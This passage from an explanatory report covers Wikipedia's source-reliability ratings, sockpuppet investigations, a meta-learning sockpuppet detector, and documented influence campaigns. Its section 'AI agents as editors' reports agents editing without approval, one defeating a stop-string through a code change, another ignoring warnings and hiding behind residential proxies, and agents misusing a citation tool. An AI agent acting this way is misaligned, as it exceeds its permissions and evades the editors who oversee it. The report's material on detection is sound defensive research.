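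The program performed worst in small editions, where it had the least data. In English, it needed about 10,000 revisions to give stable results. When trained separately on each edition's climate articles, it beat random guessing in all of the large editions but only 44% of the small ones. The English version of the program did worse than guessing in over 70% of small editions.

Combining data from all languages worked better. The researchers replaced each measurement with a site's rank within its own edition, so that a site in the top tenth for permanence in Uzbek counted the same as one in the top tenth in German. A program trained on these combined ranks beat random guessing in more than 65% of small-edition tests. It outperformed a program trained on the small edition alone in 47% of the tests and did about equally well in another 21%.

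All these tests used English labels as the correct answers, even for other languages. If Russian editors consistently keep a newspaper that English editors reject, the program loses points for describing Russian editors' behavior accurately. Some of the drop outside English could therefore reflect disagreement between communities rather than error. A test against each community's own labels would settle this, but it would be hard to run because so few editions have lists.

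### The score that Wikimedia offers to developers

Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial data service, already supplies a related score for each article. Its *Parsing Wikipedia References with Quality Scoring Models* describes a reference risk score that combines the quality of all the references on a page. A higher score means less reliable references. A companion score estimates how much of the text still needs a citation.

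The data behind the score are more useful for rating publishers than the score is. An engineering request on Wikimedia Phabricator describes a database, meant to be updated monthly, with a row for each website in each language edition. Each row includes the number of articles that cite the site, the number of editors who have added it, how long citations to it last, and its labels on the local and English lists. Unlisted sites also get a row if someone has cited them.

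In the example lookup for "Castle", a developer would receive each site's label, if it had one, and its survival ratio, which is the typical share of edits that its citations outlast.

| Site | English label in the data | Survival ratio | Articles citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Mexican history museum | None | 0.97 | 6 |
| The Guardian | No consensus | 0.91 | 185,332 |
| Google Books | None | 0.89 | 583,492 |
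| Brill | None | 0.83 | 3,724 |
| Academia.edu | No consensus | 0.81 | 25,453 |
| YouTube | Generally unreliable | 0.69 | 231,207 |

YouTube comes last, as expected, but the museum's excellent ratio is based on only five editors. Brill scores well below The Guardian, but that is not good evidence that academic books are less accurate than newspapers. The Guardian's label is also odd, because editors have long rated the newspaper generally reliable. The label may come from a separate entry for the paper's blogs, in which case the database has reduced two ratings to one. An editor quoted in another Wikimedia Phabricator task warned about this kind of simplification, writing that reliability is "far from just a binary reliable/unreliable switch".

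The Wikipedia article "Castle" had an overall reference risk of 0, even though it cited YouTube. That fits the researchers' original definition, which counts only deprecated and blacklisted sources. But Wikimedia Enterprise says the score depends on factors such as a domain's chance of survival, and its sample output shows a risk of 0.74. Under the original definition, that score would mean about three-quarters of the article's citations pointed to deprecated or blacklisted sources, while the average is below 1%. The sample number may be invented, but a developer should find out which definition applies before choosing a cut-off.

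Neither the product description nor the engineering request gives the score's accuracy. In the request, the questions about speed, retraining and the size of the training data are blank. The F1 figures from D'Ignazi and colleagues don't show the score's accuracy either, because they are for a different program.

The documentation warns against using the score for a website with no history in the relevant Wikipedia edition. The engineer who looked up "Castle" doubted that the software could distinguish a site nobody had ever cited from one that editors had completely removed. The difference matters to a developer worried about planted sources, because editors may have removed the second site after recognising it as propaganda.

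Enterprise's other credibility signals mostly concern Wikipedia's own text. Wikimedia Enterprise says customers can see whether administrators have restricted editing of an article, how experienced its latest editor is and how likely other editors are to undo the latest change. These signals could help a developer avoid copying an article in the minutes between vandalism and its removal, but they would also produce false alarms. In the company's example, the model estimated a 72% chance that an edit would be undone, though its author had made 1,632 edits and was apparently just simplifying a table cell.

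An early Enterprise plan on Wikimedia Phabricator was closer to what supporters of the ratings want. It would have turned the perennial sources list directly into a signal for customers, with tags such as "banned" and "considered reliable", and updated it every month.

### How few people do the rating

Wikimedia Enterprise reports more than 100,000 active editors across all language editions and Wikipedia's sister projects. Wikipedia has 68 million articles, according to InternetUA's October 2026 summary of a Guardian article, so each active editor would have to look after up to 680. Even that ratio overstates the volunteers' capacity, because Wikimedia's statistics on language editions count anyone who has made one edit in the past 30 days as active. English Wikipedia has about 800 administrators, or roughly one for every 9,000 articles.

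Only a small fraction of editors take part in rating sources. The Daily Mail vote drew 84 people, a large turnout for this kind of discussion. Levivich complained in 2024 that the list included sources that fewer than five people had discussed, and others that nobody had discussed in five or ten years. Some discussions happened only because somebody wanted to add an entry. Levivich proposed requiring at least three discussions within the past five or ten years, each with at least five participants.

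Others strongly objected. One argued that a lack of discussion about a source often means its label is working, and that requiring more discussions would slow editors down when new misinformation sites appear all the time. Levivich dropped the proposal within days. Both sides have a point, and a developer can use different rules for different sources. Since the list links to its discussions, the developer could apply Levivich's stricter test before excluding a large newspaper and accept a verdict from two people when deciding whether to lower the weight of an obscure website.

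The German tabloid Bild shows how weak the basis for a label can be. In December 2024 an editor asked why the list called it generally unreliable after only three discussions with a few participants each. Another replied that the German Press Council had sanctioned Bild more than 200 times since 1986, including 26 times in 2021. The first editor objected that many of those sanctions concerned privacy, which has no bearing on whether a story is true. Less than two hours later, the editor who had defended the label opened a request for comment to settle the matter. The rating may well have been right, but editors had not properly tested it until one of them happened to question it.

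Some editors also complain about how people use the labels. One said that others treat the list as an excuse to strip deprecated sources from every article without considering the context, and wanted to reform or abolish the list. A program that learns from editors' behavior can count one person's mass deletion as many separate judgments about a source.

### More text to check and fewer visitors

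AI has added to the volunteers' work. Anyone can now generate a plausible article with citations in seconds, while an editor still has to open each source to see whether it supports the text. In March 2026, Wikipedia's editors banned AI-generated content. 404 Media quoted a statement that more and more reports to administrators had concerned language models and that editors "were being overwhelmed".

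The ban gives editors a reason to delete such text without a long argument, but somebody still has to recognise it, whether a person pasted it in or an AI agent made the edit without approval. The ban covers what people add to Wikipedia, not the websites they cite. A network of AI-written news sites can keep producing potential sources, and editors must notice each one before they can discuss it.

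Meanwhile, chatbots and search engines increasingly answer questions without sending people to Wikipedia. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports on a University of Washington paper that found Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reduced search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes how the researchers measured referrals. The fall is modest, but it covers only one product and leaves out people who ask a chatbot and never open a search engine.

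The Wikimedia Foundation worries about losing contributors as well as readers. Claessens (2026) reports in *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* that the Foundation presented a strategy to keep the encyclopedia from disappearing behind chatbots at Wikimania 2026, the movement's annual conference. People usually start editing after seeing a mistake in an article they were reading, so fewer visits could eventually mean fewer volunteers. The referral figure doesn't show that this has happened, and the effect might be small if most of the people who stop visiting only wanted a quick fact.

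## How Wikipedia detects coordinated accounts

Some publishers got their rating from a discussion between two people, so one person with three accounts could decide a rating alone. Wikipedia's editors call such accounts sockpuppets when the person uses them to deceive others, and follow a public procedure to find them. An AI developer has a similar problem when one owner publishes the same story on a hundred websites that look independent. Some of the editors' methods would help with this, but others depend on records that nobody keeps for the web as a whole.

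Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy lets people use a second account for purposes such as running a bot or editing a subject that could get them into trouble with their family or employer. They break the policy if they use it to make a view look more popular, get round a block, or argue the other side badly on purpose to make it look foolish. An investigator therefore has to show both that one person runs the accounts and that the person misused them.

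### From a complaint to an archive

Suppose two accounts keep adding links to the news site that invented the minister's bribe, and both defend the site whenever editors discuss its rating. An editor who suspects one person runs both accounts opens a case on a public page, under the name of the older account. The complaint must include diffs, which are links that show what each edit changed. Under the rules on Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page, nobody will investigate a vague complaint. The complainant doesn't have to notify the accused and usually shouldn't.

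The diffs might show that both accounts misspelled the site's name in the same way, or that the second began editing an hour after an administrator blocked the first. Anyone can add evidence, and the accused can reply. An administrator or a clerk (an experienced editor who helps run the investigations) then compares the accounts' behavior. According to Wikipedia's *Guide to filing cases*, this comparison is enough to decide most cases. Wikipedia's page on dealing with sockpuppets ranks behavior as the most important evidence.

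Anyone can ask for a checkuser to look at the technical records, commonly because the behavior is suspicious but inconclusive or because the person may be running more accounts than anyone has noticed. A clerk decides whether the request meets the criteria, and a checkuser then decides separately whether to look. The checkuser compares the IP addresses behind the accounts and posts a finding of "confirmed", "likely", "possible", "unlikely", "unrelated" or "inconclusive".

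An experienced editor makes the final decision from all the evidence. Administrators block the sockpuppets indefinitely and decide separately what to do about the main account. A person who is under an indefinite block counts as banned from the site if checkusers confirm sockpuppetry on two later occasions. A clerk then puts the case in a public archive with any earlier cases about the same person, so editors can compare suspicious new accounts with the earlier accounts.

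All this takes a lot of volunteers' time. On 11 December 2025 the investigations page listed about 80 unfinished cases, and the oldest had been there since August. In 35 of them a checkuser had finished, but someone still had to act on the result. A single volunteer had made the latest official entry in about two-fifths of the unfinished cases.

### Why technical records seldom settle a case

An IP address identifies an internet connection rather than a person. Two students in the same library may share one, and one person can use a home connection for the first account and a phone's mobile connection for the second. A checkuser can find a technical link between accounts but can't prove that they are unrelated, so editors may still block accounts that a checkuser called unrelated if their behavior strongly suggests a connection.

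Blablubbs explains in *How to file a good SPI* (sockpuppet investigation) that checkusers can sometimes get technical data on accounts that have been inactive for months or years, but that this becomes much less likely over time. A complaint about someone whose blocked account has been idle for years therefore has to be strong enough without technical evidence.

Checkusers also have to protect people's privacy. They may not "fish", meaning inspect an account's records without a good reason specific to that account. They won't run a check for someone who wants to prove their innocence, and a check couldn't prove it. They almost never publicly connect a named account with an IP address. Wikipedia's harassment policy forbids editors from posting another editor's real name, employer or outside profiles unless that person has already disclosed them on Wikipedia. An investigator who finds such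 evidence has to send it to the checkusers privately.

Ordinary editors have also recently lost some technical evidence. Wikipedia used to display the IP address of anyone who edited without logging in. Since 4 November 2025, it has displayed a temporary account name instead. The Signpost reported that only administrators and editors with a special permission would be able to see the IP address.

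These rules exist for good reasons, but they prevent outsiders from checking part of the work. A developer can examine the diffs in an archived case and judge whether the behavior looks suspicious, but if the case depended on a checkuser's finding, the developer has to trust the checkuser.

### When the accounts belong to different people

Accounts can work together even when each belongs to a different person. In off-site coordination, which editors often call "meatpuppetry", people agree outside Wikipedia to edit or vote together on it. Canvassing, the charge against Sanger, is slightly different because the people who answer a selective invitation may each vote sincerely without agreeing on anything. In both cases, a checkuser would see different people on different connections.

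The best evidence of coordination would be the messages in which people planned it, but these are often in private chats, and an editor who published them might reveal someone's identity. Even with the messages, it can be hard to tell forbidden coordination from normal cooperation. In Wikipedia's *Preliminary statements*, from a dispute among editors who write about tropical storms, one editor alleged that a large part of the group had engaged in "stealth canvassing" by discussing a complaint off the site before members joined in large numbers. The same editor described agreeing on something privately with another member and then posting it on Wikipedia. This account comes from only one side of the dispute.

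Wikipedia's editors partly avoid the problem of detecting coordinated accounts by not trying to establish who is behind each one. In 2005 the Arbitration Committee ruled that editors may treat several accounts as one person when it is unclear whether they belong to one person or to several people with similar habits. Editors also give little weight to new accounts that join a discussion to repeat the same opinion. If a propaganda site sent fifty followers to defend its rating, a competent editor judging the outcome of the discussion would mostly ignore them.

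This works much less well against established editors. Five experienced editors who privately agree on a publisher's rating could decide a small discussion, and their comments would look the same as those of five who reached the same opinion independently. Administrators have sometimes sanctioned longer-standing editors for failing to show independent judgment, but such a failure is hard to prove.

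### A program that studies one accused account

Most cases depend on behavior, so a program might be able to do some of the comparing. In *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, Raszewski and De Kock (2025) collected data from 23,610 past investigations. They used edit summaries, the short notes in which editors describe their changes. For comparison, they added summaries by other editors who worked on the same articles during the same period.

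Earlier programs learned from several of a person's accounts at once. An investigator with a new case doesn't yet know which accounts belong together, so Raszewski and De Kock set a harder task. In each case, the program could learn only from the person's account with the most edits and from some edits by innocent editors. It then had to pick out the edits the person had made with their other accounts.

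One account often provides very little text, so the program needs a good starting point. The researchers trained a general model on 12,194 old cases. For each case, they copied the model, trained the copy briefly on that case and moved the general model part of the way towards the result:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + 0.2\,(\theta' - \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the general model's parameters and $\theta'$ for the trained copy's. After many cases, the general model can learn a new person's habits quickly. This technique is called meta-learning.

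The researchers tested the program on 1,355 other cases. The table compares its precision and recall in spotting sockpuppets' edits with those of other methods.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 34.5% | 50.1% |
| Training on the new case alone | 59.7% | 69.9% |
| Training on all the old cases merged together, then on the new case | 51.5% | 74.8% |
| Meta-learning | 69.4% | 70.8% |
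| Perfect on edits with a summary, guessing on the rest | 95.4% | 81.7% |

Meta-learning raised precision by about 10 points over training on the new case alone and hardly changed recall. Precision is the right thing to improve, because a person who is falsely accused can lose an account they have used for years. But about three in ten of the flagged edits still came from someone else. Raszewski and De Kock conclude that the program can't replace human investigators, though it could give them extra evidence or suggest cases to examine.

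The last row of the table shows the limits of using edit summaries. About a quarter of the edits had no summary, and sockpuppets made nearly two-thirds of those. A blank summary is therefore slightly suspicious, but it contains no text to analyze. The researchers suggest adding the text that each edit changed, which would give the program much more to compare.

These scores are for individual edits, but an investigator wants to know about accounts. Combining an account's edits might be more reliable, but the study didn't measure this. The cases also came from Wikipedia's list of confirmed sockpuppets, so the program learned only from people who got caught and might do worse on those who disguise themselves better.

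### Why searching everyone would fail

About a third of the edits in these tests came from sockpuppets. On Wikipedia as a whole the share is far smaller, which lowers precision just as it did in the example of unlisted websites. If $p$ is the share of accounts that are sockpuppets, $d$ the share of sockpuppets the program detects and $f$ the share of innocent accounts it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

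If 100 of 100,000 accounts were sockpuppets, a program that detects 90% of sockpuppets and wrongly flags only 2% of innocent accounts would catch 90 sockpuppets but also flag 1,998 innocent accounts. Only 90 of the 2,088 flagged accounts, or about 4%, would be sockpuppets. For half the flagged accounts to be sockpuppets, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. The meta-learning program's results imply a much higher rate, with roughly 15–20% of innocent edits wrongly flagged.

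Suppose instead that editors have already complained about 200 accounts and that half of them are guilty. The same imaginary program would catch 90 guilty accounts and flag 2 innocent ones, so 98% of the accounts it flagged would be guilty. This is a good practical reason, besides privacy, to start with a complaint and forbid checkusers from searching for guilty accounts without one.

More evidence also helps. If the 2,088 flagged accounts went through a second test with the same error rates, 81 guilty accounts and about 40 innocent ones would remain, so about two-thirds would be guilty. This assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Two colleagues in an office may share an IP address, edit at the same hours and care about the same subjects, so an investigator who counted these as three separate clues would be much too confident.

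### What carries over to websites

An investigator looking for a network of websites can make many of the same comparisons, but has to rule out an innocent explanation for each match.

| Evidence | Accounts on Wikipedia | Websites | Innocent explanation for websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control | IP addresses, which checkusers can see | Same registered owner, server or advertising account | One company openly owns several newspapers |
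| Style | Similar wording and the same mistakes | Same page template | Many sites use the same free template |
| Timing | Exact time of every edit | Publishing times | Several sites schedule the same agency story |
| Copying | Same text or links in different articles | Same articles, sometimes in translation | Newspapers print agency reports and press releases |
| Mutual support | Votes on the same side | Links to one another | Sites about the same subject often link to each other |

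Viginum traced the sites in the Pravda network to a single company, so a developer can reasonably treat the whole network as one publisher. This shared ownership is stronger evidence than copying alone, because unrelated sites that no propaganda operation controls could republish the same pro-Kremlin sources if their owners liked the stories.

Searching the whole web for networks of sites would produce many false alarms, like searching all of Wikipedia's accounts. Even among the roughly 530,000 websites in Ostendorff's sample, a program with a 2% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag over 10,000. A developer would do better to start with a site that someone has already exposed and look for others that resemble it in several ways, much as Wikipedia's investigators work outwards from a suspicious account.

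Developers already have some of the evidence, because they look for pages with nearly identical text when they remove near-copies from a corpus. Before deleting the extra copies, a developer could record which sites repeatedly appear together in groups of matching pages. Reworded articles and translations would be harder to match.

The Arbitration Committee's 2005 rule may be the most useful thing to borrow. A developer could count sites that consistently publish the same material as one source, without proving that they share an owner. A system like ReliabilityRAG, which looks for the largest group of pages that agree, would then count 150 copies of a propaganda story as one page instead of 150. The rule is also fair to honest publishers, because forty newspapers that print the same agency report are only passing on one reporter's work.

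A developer has much less evidence than Wikipedia's investigators do. Wikipedia keeps a public history of almost every edit, with its time and the account that made it. Common Crawl saves a page only occasionally, so a site's owner can change the page or its date between visits without leaving a record. The closest equivalent to a checkuser's records is the customer data of hosting companies and domain registrars, which a developer normally can't inspect.

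Publishers suspected of coordination also have less protection than Wikipedia editors. An editor accused of sockpuppetry can read the diffs and respond on the case page, but a publisher whose site is dropped from a training corpus may never find out or get a chance to explain that its twin site is a licensed translation. A developer could make this fairer by publishing its list of suspected networks, with the evidence, and reviewing any that a publisher disputes. It could also exclude only networks with strong evidence against them and apply the one-vote rule to the rest, since wrongly applying that rule does less damage than wrongly excluding a site.

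### AI agents as editors

Both kinds of evidence are weaker when the editor is an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes the best-known case, an account of that name that began editing Wikipedia in early March 2026 on subjects such as AI safety and forecasting. The agent's blog, quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, lists articles on Long Bets, Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight among its work.

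Volunteers who check new articles recognised the account's writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account then posted that it was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude, and an editor blocked it. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports that it was blocked for running as a bot without approval. The agent's operator, technology executive Bryan Jacobs, had told it to edit Wikipedia because he thought important material was missing. The agent chose the articles and made the changes without asking him.

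Editors also tried using a string of characters meant to make Claude-based systems stop. It worked the first time but failed about a week later. An editor checked the agent's public code and found that somebody had changed the code in the meantime.

The agent was easy to identify because its articles read like AI output and it admitted what it was. The Wikipedian reports that a second suspected agent appeared on 19 March. It ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home internet connections. To a checkuser, several accounts run this way might look like unrelated households. Editors blocked this account too, but some worry about agents that edit slowly and carefully, because Wikipedia's bot rules were mainly a response to programs that edit too fast.

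Writing style may become a poor guide as well. Raszewski and De Kock expect people who run sockpuppets to hide their style with language models. Two strangers who use the same model may also sound alike, and could be mistaken for one person. The accounts' goal is harder to disguise. If ten accounts with different styles and IP addresses all add links to the same obscure news site, an editor can still notice the links.

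Nobody knows how many agents are editing. A graph published in The Signpost in October 2025 showed edits by accounts blocked for using language models doubling about every 100 days. At that rate, they would grow more than twelvefold in a year, though some of the growth could come from editors getting better at spotting AI text. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed Wikipedia's March 2026 rule against such text, warned that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

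On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation reported finding edits by agents it believes OpenAI ran. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the statement at length. Almost all the edits were tests in sandboxes, which are practice pages, and none were on pages that general readers would normally see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool. The Foundation thinks these were attempts to use the tool to fetch data from other websites. The rules for bots require community approval, but nobody had requested it for these agents.

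The agents also tried and failed to misuse a note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts. Their millions of automated requests may have contributed to a partial outage of a data service in May. The Foundation found no evidence that the agents had broken into its systems or used them to coordinate, though some had left notes there about their tasks. OpenAI didn't respond to requests for comment, according to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*.

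The report therefore gives no reason to think that these agents put false claims or bad sources into articles, but it is more worrying as evidence about detection. The Foundation started looking only after news reports about similar incidents elsewhere, and it concentrated on OpenAI's agents, so it could have missed those of other operators. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* that Selena Deckelmann, the Foundation's chief product and technology officer, expressed concern about how hard it had been to investigate the activity and work out who was responsible. She wants AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify. That would help with companies that cooperate, but a propagandist could run an agent that doesn't identify itself.

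## Documented influence campaigns on Wikipedia

Companies, governments and activists were trying to influence Wikipedia articles long before AI agents could edit them. Developers can learn from these campaigns which tactics editors catch, how long catching them takes and how much of the changed text stays in the articles.

The strength of the evidence varies widely between cases. A claim counts as proved if anyone can check it in public records, such as an article's edit history. It counts as officially found if the Arbitration Committee, the checkusers or the Wikimedia Foundation reached it, sometimes from evidence they can't publish, and as alleged if only outsiders have made it. Most cases mix these grades because it is much easier to show that someone made an edit than to show why.

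### Links to the Pravda network

In March 2025 DFRLab and CheckFirst, a research company based in Finland, searched Wikipedia for links to the Pravda network. They found 1,907 links to 162 of the network's websites, on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* gives these counts:

| Language edition | Links | Share of all links |
|---|---|---|
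| Russian | 922 | 48% |
| Ukrainian | 580 | 30% |
| English | 133 | 7% |
| French | 28 | 1.5% |
| Bashkir | 28 | 1.5% |
| Chinese | 25 | 1.3% |
| Tatar | 25 | 1.3% |
| German | 19 | 1.0% |
| Polish | 17 | 0.9% |
| 35 other editions together | 130 | 7% |

CheckFirst published data proving that these links existed. They were rare on the English Wikipedia, which had 133 of them across nearly seven million articles.

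The claim that propagandists planted these links is only an allegation. DFRLab infers a coordinated strategy from bursts of new links in particular months and from biographies of the same people in several languages. But ordinary editors also add links in bursts when something happens, and they translate one another's biographies. The theory also fits poorly with the Ukrainian edition, where many of the affected articles list Russian military losses and openly call the war an invasion, which a pro-Kremlin propagandist would be unlikely to want.

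A more mundane explanation is that editors needed a source and cited what they found. The site they linked to most was crimea-news.com, which DFRLab considers the first version of the network. An editor writing about a minor event in Crimea may have had few other sources, so this could be another data void.

Links to Pravda sites can do harm even if nobody planted them. The sites copy Russian state media, so an editor who would never cite RT may cite RT's words at a different address. A developer who adopts Wikipedia's rating of RT would also need to apply it to the addresses where RT's articles are copied. Developers often strip out footnotes when they prepare Wikipedia's text for training, so the model gets the sentence without the link that would have shown where it came from.

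DFRLab found that editors added the links much faster after February 2022, so some had probably been in place for up to three years. CheckFirst's *"Pravda" Network* called on the Wikimedia Foundation to act. No one seems to have published a count of the links editors have since removed, although anyone with the list of domains could repeat the search.

### Paid editing

In August 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that English Wikipedia's editors had blocked 381 accounts, known as Orangemoody after the first one the editors identified. The people behind the accounts looked for businesses and artists whose draft articles reviewers had rejected, and offered to get an article published for a fee. Some customers later received demands for further payments to protect their articles from deletion.

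Checkusers officially confirmed the scheme by linking the accounts. The edits they examined ran from late April to early August 2015, though the scheme had probably started earlier. Editors then deleted 210 articles that the accounts had created. This clean-up could be fairly complete because the accounts had written whole new articles, which editors can delete without damaging anyone else's work.

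Changes to existing articles are harder to clean up. In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, reported that the London public relations firm Portland Communications had hired middlemen to change its clients' Wikipedia pages. The middlemen didn't disclose that they were paid, which breaks Wikipedia's terms of use. The clients included the state of Qatar, one of Libya's rival governments and a failing billion-dollar philanthropy project, according to the Bureau's *To put it simply, it’s hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia*.

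The alleged edits date from 2016 to 2024. Briefly's *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages* says that a subcontractor, Web3 Consulting, made many of the earlier ones. It also says that nothing suggests Portland's founder, Tim Allan, ordered or knew of the changes. Before the 2022 football World Cup, editors working for Qatar buried critical reporting about its human rights record, according to Particle.news' *Investigation Alleges PR Firm Founded by Starmer Aide Orchestrated Covert Wikipedia Edits*. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported in its newsletter that other edits obscured a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen.

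The edits are public, but Portland's part in them remains alleged. The Bureau's case depends on industry sources who had signed non-disclosure agreements and whose names it has to protect. Neither Portland nor Qatar replied to its questions. Particle.news reports that Wikipedia eventually banned a network of accounts linked to Web3, and the ban supports the claim that somebody was breaking the rules but doesn't identify who was paying.

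People who run these campaigns know that small changes last longer. In Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), the researcher Alberto Fittarelli says such edits seem credible "precisely because they are hardly noticeable". Source ratings offer little protection against them. If an editor shortens a paragraph about migrant workers and moves it to the bottom of the article, the paragraph still cites the same good newspapers, so the article's reference risk doesn't change.

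In March 2026 an account on X presented the Bureau's investigation as proof that Wikipedia was "corrupt to its core", and Elon Musk endorsed the post. The Bureau called this a complete distortion, because its reporting had shown how hard it is to get paid edits past Wikipedia's editors. Paid editing seems to be difficult but still possible. A firm that has to hire intermediaries and work in tiny steps is clearly meeting resistance, but the Bureau dated some of the edits to a decade before it published. The number of undetected paid edits is unknown.

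### The war in Ukraine

In an October 2022 study, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tried a different way of finding campaigns. Its researchers identified 86 accounts that had edited the English article on the Russo-Ukrainian war and that Wikipedia later blocked. They mapped which other pages those accounts had edited, to see whether some accounts repeatedly edited the same pages. They also looked for edits that added links to Russian state-affiliated media.

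Some of the edits matched the Kremlin's version of events, and some accounts might have divided up the work on a page to attract less attention. The blocks are official, but the study couldn't show that the Russian government was involved, so state interference remains an allegation.

The method can only study editors whom Wikipedia has already blocked, and Wikipedia blocks people for insults and spam as well as for propaganda. Overlap between accounts is also weak evidence by itself, since people who care about a war will edit the same pages anyway. Drawing the same map for 86 editors of the article who were never blocked would show whether the two groups look different.

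### The Arbitration Committee's 2025 decision

The largest set of official findings concerns the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. On 23 January 2025 the Arbitration Committee closed its fifth case on the subject. It banned eight editors from the topic indefinitely, six of them pro-Palestinian and two pro-Israel, according to The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors*.

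One of the two pro-Israel editors also received a suspended site-wide ban. A new complaint within 12 months could bring it into force, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Topic Bans 8 Editors from Israel-Palestine Area* (2025). The arbitrators had voted 8–6 against banning this editor outright, Bri (2025) writes in The Signpost report *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*.

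The committee punished individual editors for conduct such as repeatedly undoing other people's edits, insulting them, closing debates unilaterally and misrepresenting sources. It did not rule on which articles were wrong. Developers still have reason to doubt the articles, because an editor who misrepresents a source also leaves a false sentence in the article.

The committee gave administrators a new tool, the balanced editing restriction, which allows an editor to make no more than a third of their content edits about the Israel-Palestine conflict in any 30-day period. Administrators can impose it without proving a bad motive. One arbitrator predicted that within two years the restriction would be either "forgotten or a complete quagmire".

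The arbitrators also considered a proposal to keep words such as "massacre" and "genocide" out of the titles of articles about violent clashes unless editors had agreed on them. Jewish Journal reports that they rejected it, but Bri's summary lists it among the measures they agreed on.

One of the six pro-Palestinian editors was Levivich, who a few months earlier had proposed stricter conditions for adding publishers to the perennial sources list. In a press release, ADL (2025) said that Levivich and four of the others had taken part in a bad-faith campaign against its credibility as a source. Some of the people who argue over articles on a conflict therefore also rate the sources for it. This is a reason to check the ratings on that subject with extra care, but the committee didn't find that any rating was wrong.

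### The ADL's analysis of 30 editors

Two months later, ADL's *Editing for Hate* accused 30 editors of secretly working together against Israel, including the six the committee had banned from the topic. ADL's researchers chose the 30 by looking for editors whose edits on related pages came very close together in time. They then compared them with three other groups of 30: the most active editors of the Israel-Hamas war article, the most active editors of an article on China-United States relations, and a random selection from Wikipedia's 5,000 most active editors.

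| Measure | The accused 30 | War article | China–US article | Random active editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages mentioning another member, past 12 months | 1,012 | 234 | 36 | 6 |
| Edits within an hour of another member's on the same page, past 10 years | 71,855 | 45,925 | 4,961 | 486 |
| The same, past 12 months | 19,605 | 16,063 | 815 | 42 |

The ADL's researchers picked the group's members because the gaps between their edits were short. The ADL's strongest-sounding comparison, that the group's shortest gaps were a tenth as long as those among the war article's editors, is therefore circular.

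The counts of close edits also show no clear sign of coordination beyond a shared interest. The ADL says the 30 accused editors were more than twice as active as the other groups. If everyone in a group doubles their edits to the same pages, the number of edits that fall within an hour of each other by chance will at least double, and may rise as much as fourfold. But the accused editors had only about 1.6 times as many close edits as the war article's editors over ten years, and 1.2 times as many in the past year. The comparison isn't exact, because the accused editors spread their work over more than 10,000 articles and one busy article produces a lot of close edits.

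The message count is slightly stronger evidence, at more than four times the war group's. However, the ADL counted public messages, and its own report notes that Wikipedia encourages public deliberation. Editors can also mention each other to disagree.

The ADL also found that members of the group who voted on the same proposal to keep or delete an article agreed 90% of the time, compared with 68% for the war article's editors. A simple calculation shows what this could mean. Suppose each person independently takes the group's usual side with probability $q$. Two of them agree if both take that side or neither does:

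$$\text{agreement} = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If two editors each vote for a given side with probability $q$, without communicating, they agree about 90% of the time when $q$ = 0.95 and 68% of the time when $q$ = 0.80. The ADL's figures are therefore what we would expect if the accused editors have firmer shared opinions than a group that includes both sides, but also if they were voting on instructions. A better comparison group would be 30 committed pro-Israel editors.

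Some of the group edited for six to eight hours at a stretch, and the ADL asks whether they were paid. They may have been, but retired people and enthusiasts also edit all day.

The individual edits in the report are much better evidence, because anyone can look them up. In November 2023, one member of the group removed citations to several peer-reviewed papers from the article "Palestinian political violence". In August 2024, an editor removed references to reports of sexual violence during the October 7 attacks from the article on the Gaza war. In the article on Hamas, the sentence saying that several governments call it a terrorist group moved from the second paragraph to near the end of the fourth. People did make these changes, but whether the changes were biased is a judgment about the articles, and it is still only alleged that the 30 editors planned them together.

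Google Books was the editors' most cited source, and Al Jazeera, which the wider Wikipedia community considers credible, was third. The ADL's clearest example of a bad source, PalestineRemembered.com, was thirteenth. If the articles are slanted, the slant comes mostly from what the editors chose to include and remove, so a filter based on publisher ratings would catch little of it.

The ADL also says that Arabic Wikipedia's article on Hamas praises the group, quotes its beliefs at length and, in a section on women's role in the group, advocates jihad in the first person plural. Anyone who reads Arabic can check the quotations. This accusation concerns the rules of a whole language edition rather than the actions of 30 people on English Wikipedia.

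### Replies to the ADL

After a preliminary review, a Wikimedia Foundation spokesperson said the ADL's data didn't support its "troubling and flawed conclusions". The spokesperson also said nobody had asked the Foundation for context that might have eased some of the concerns (Jewish Insider's *ADL report finds ‘malicious’ Wikipedia editors conspired to impose anti-Israel bias* (2025)). The Foundation promised a more thorough analysis.

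The ADL had welcomed the January bans as support for its complaints. A longtime editor who runs a blog about anti-Israel editing told Jewish Journal that the ADL had misread the decision, because the committee had banned people for bad behavior, not for adding bad information. The blogger also thought the committee had done far too little.

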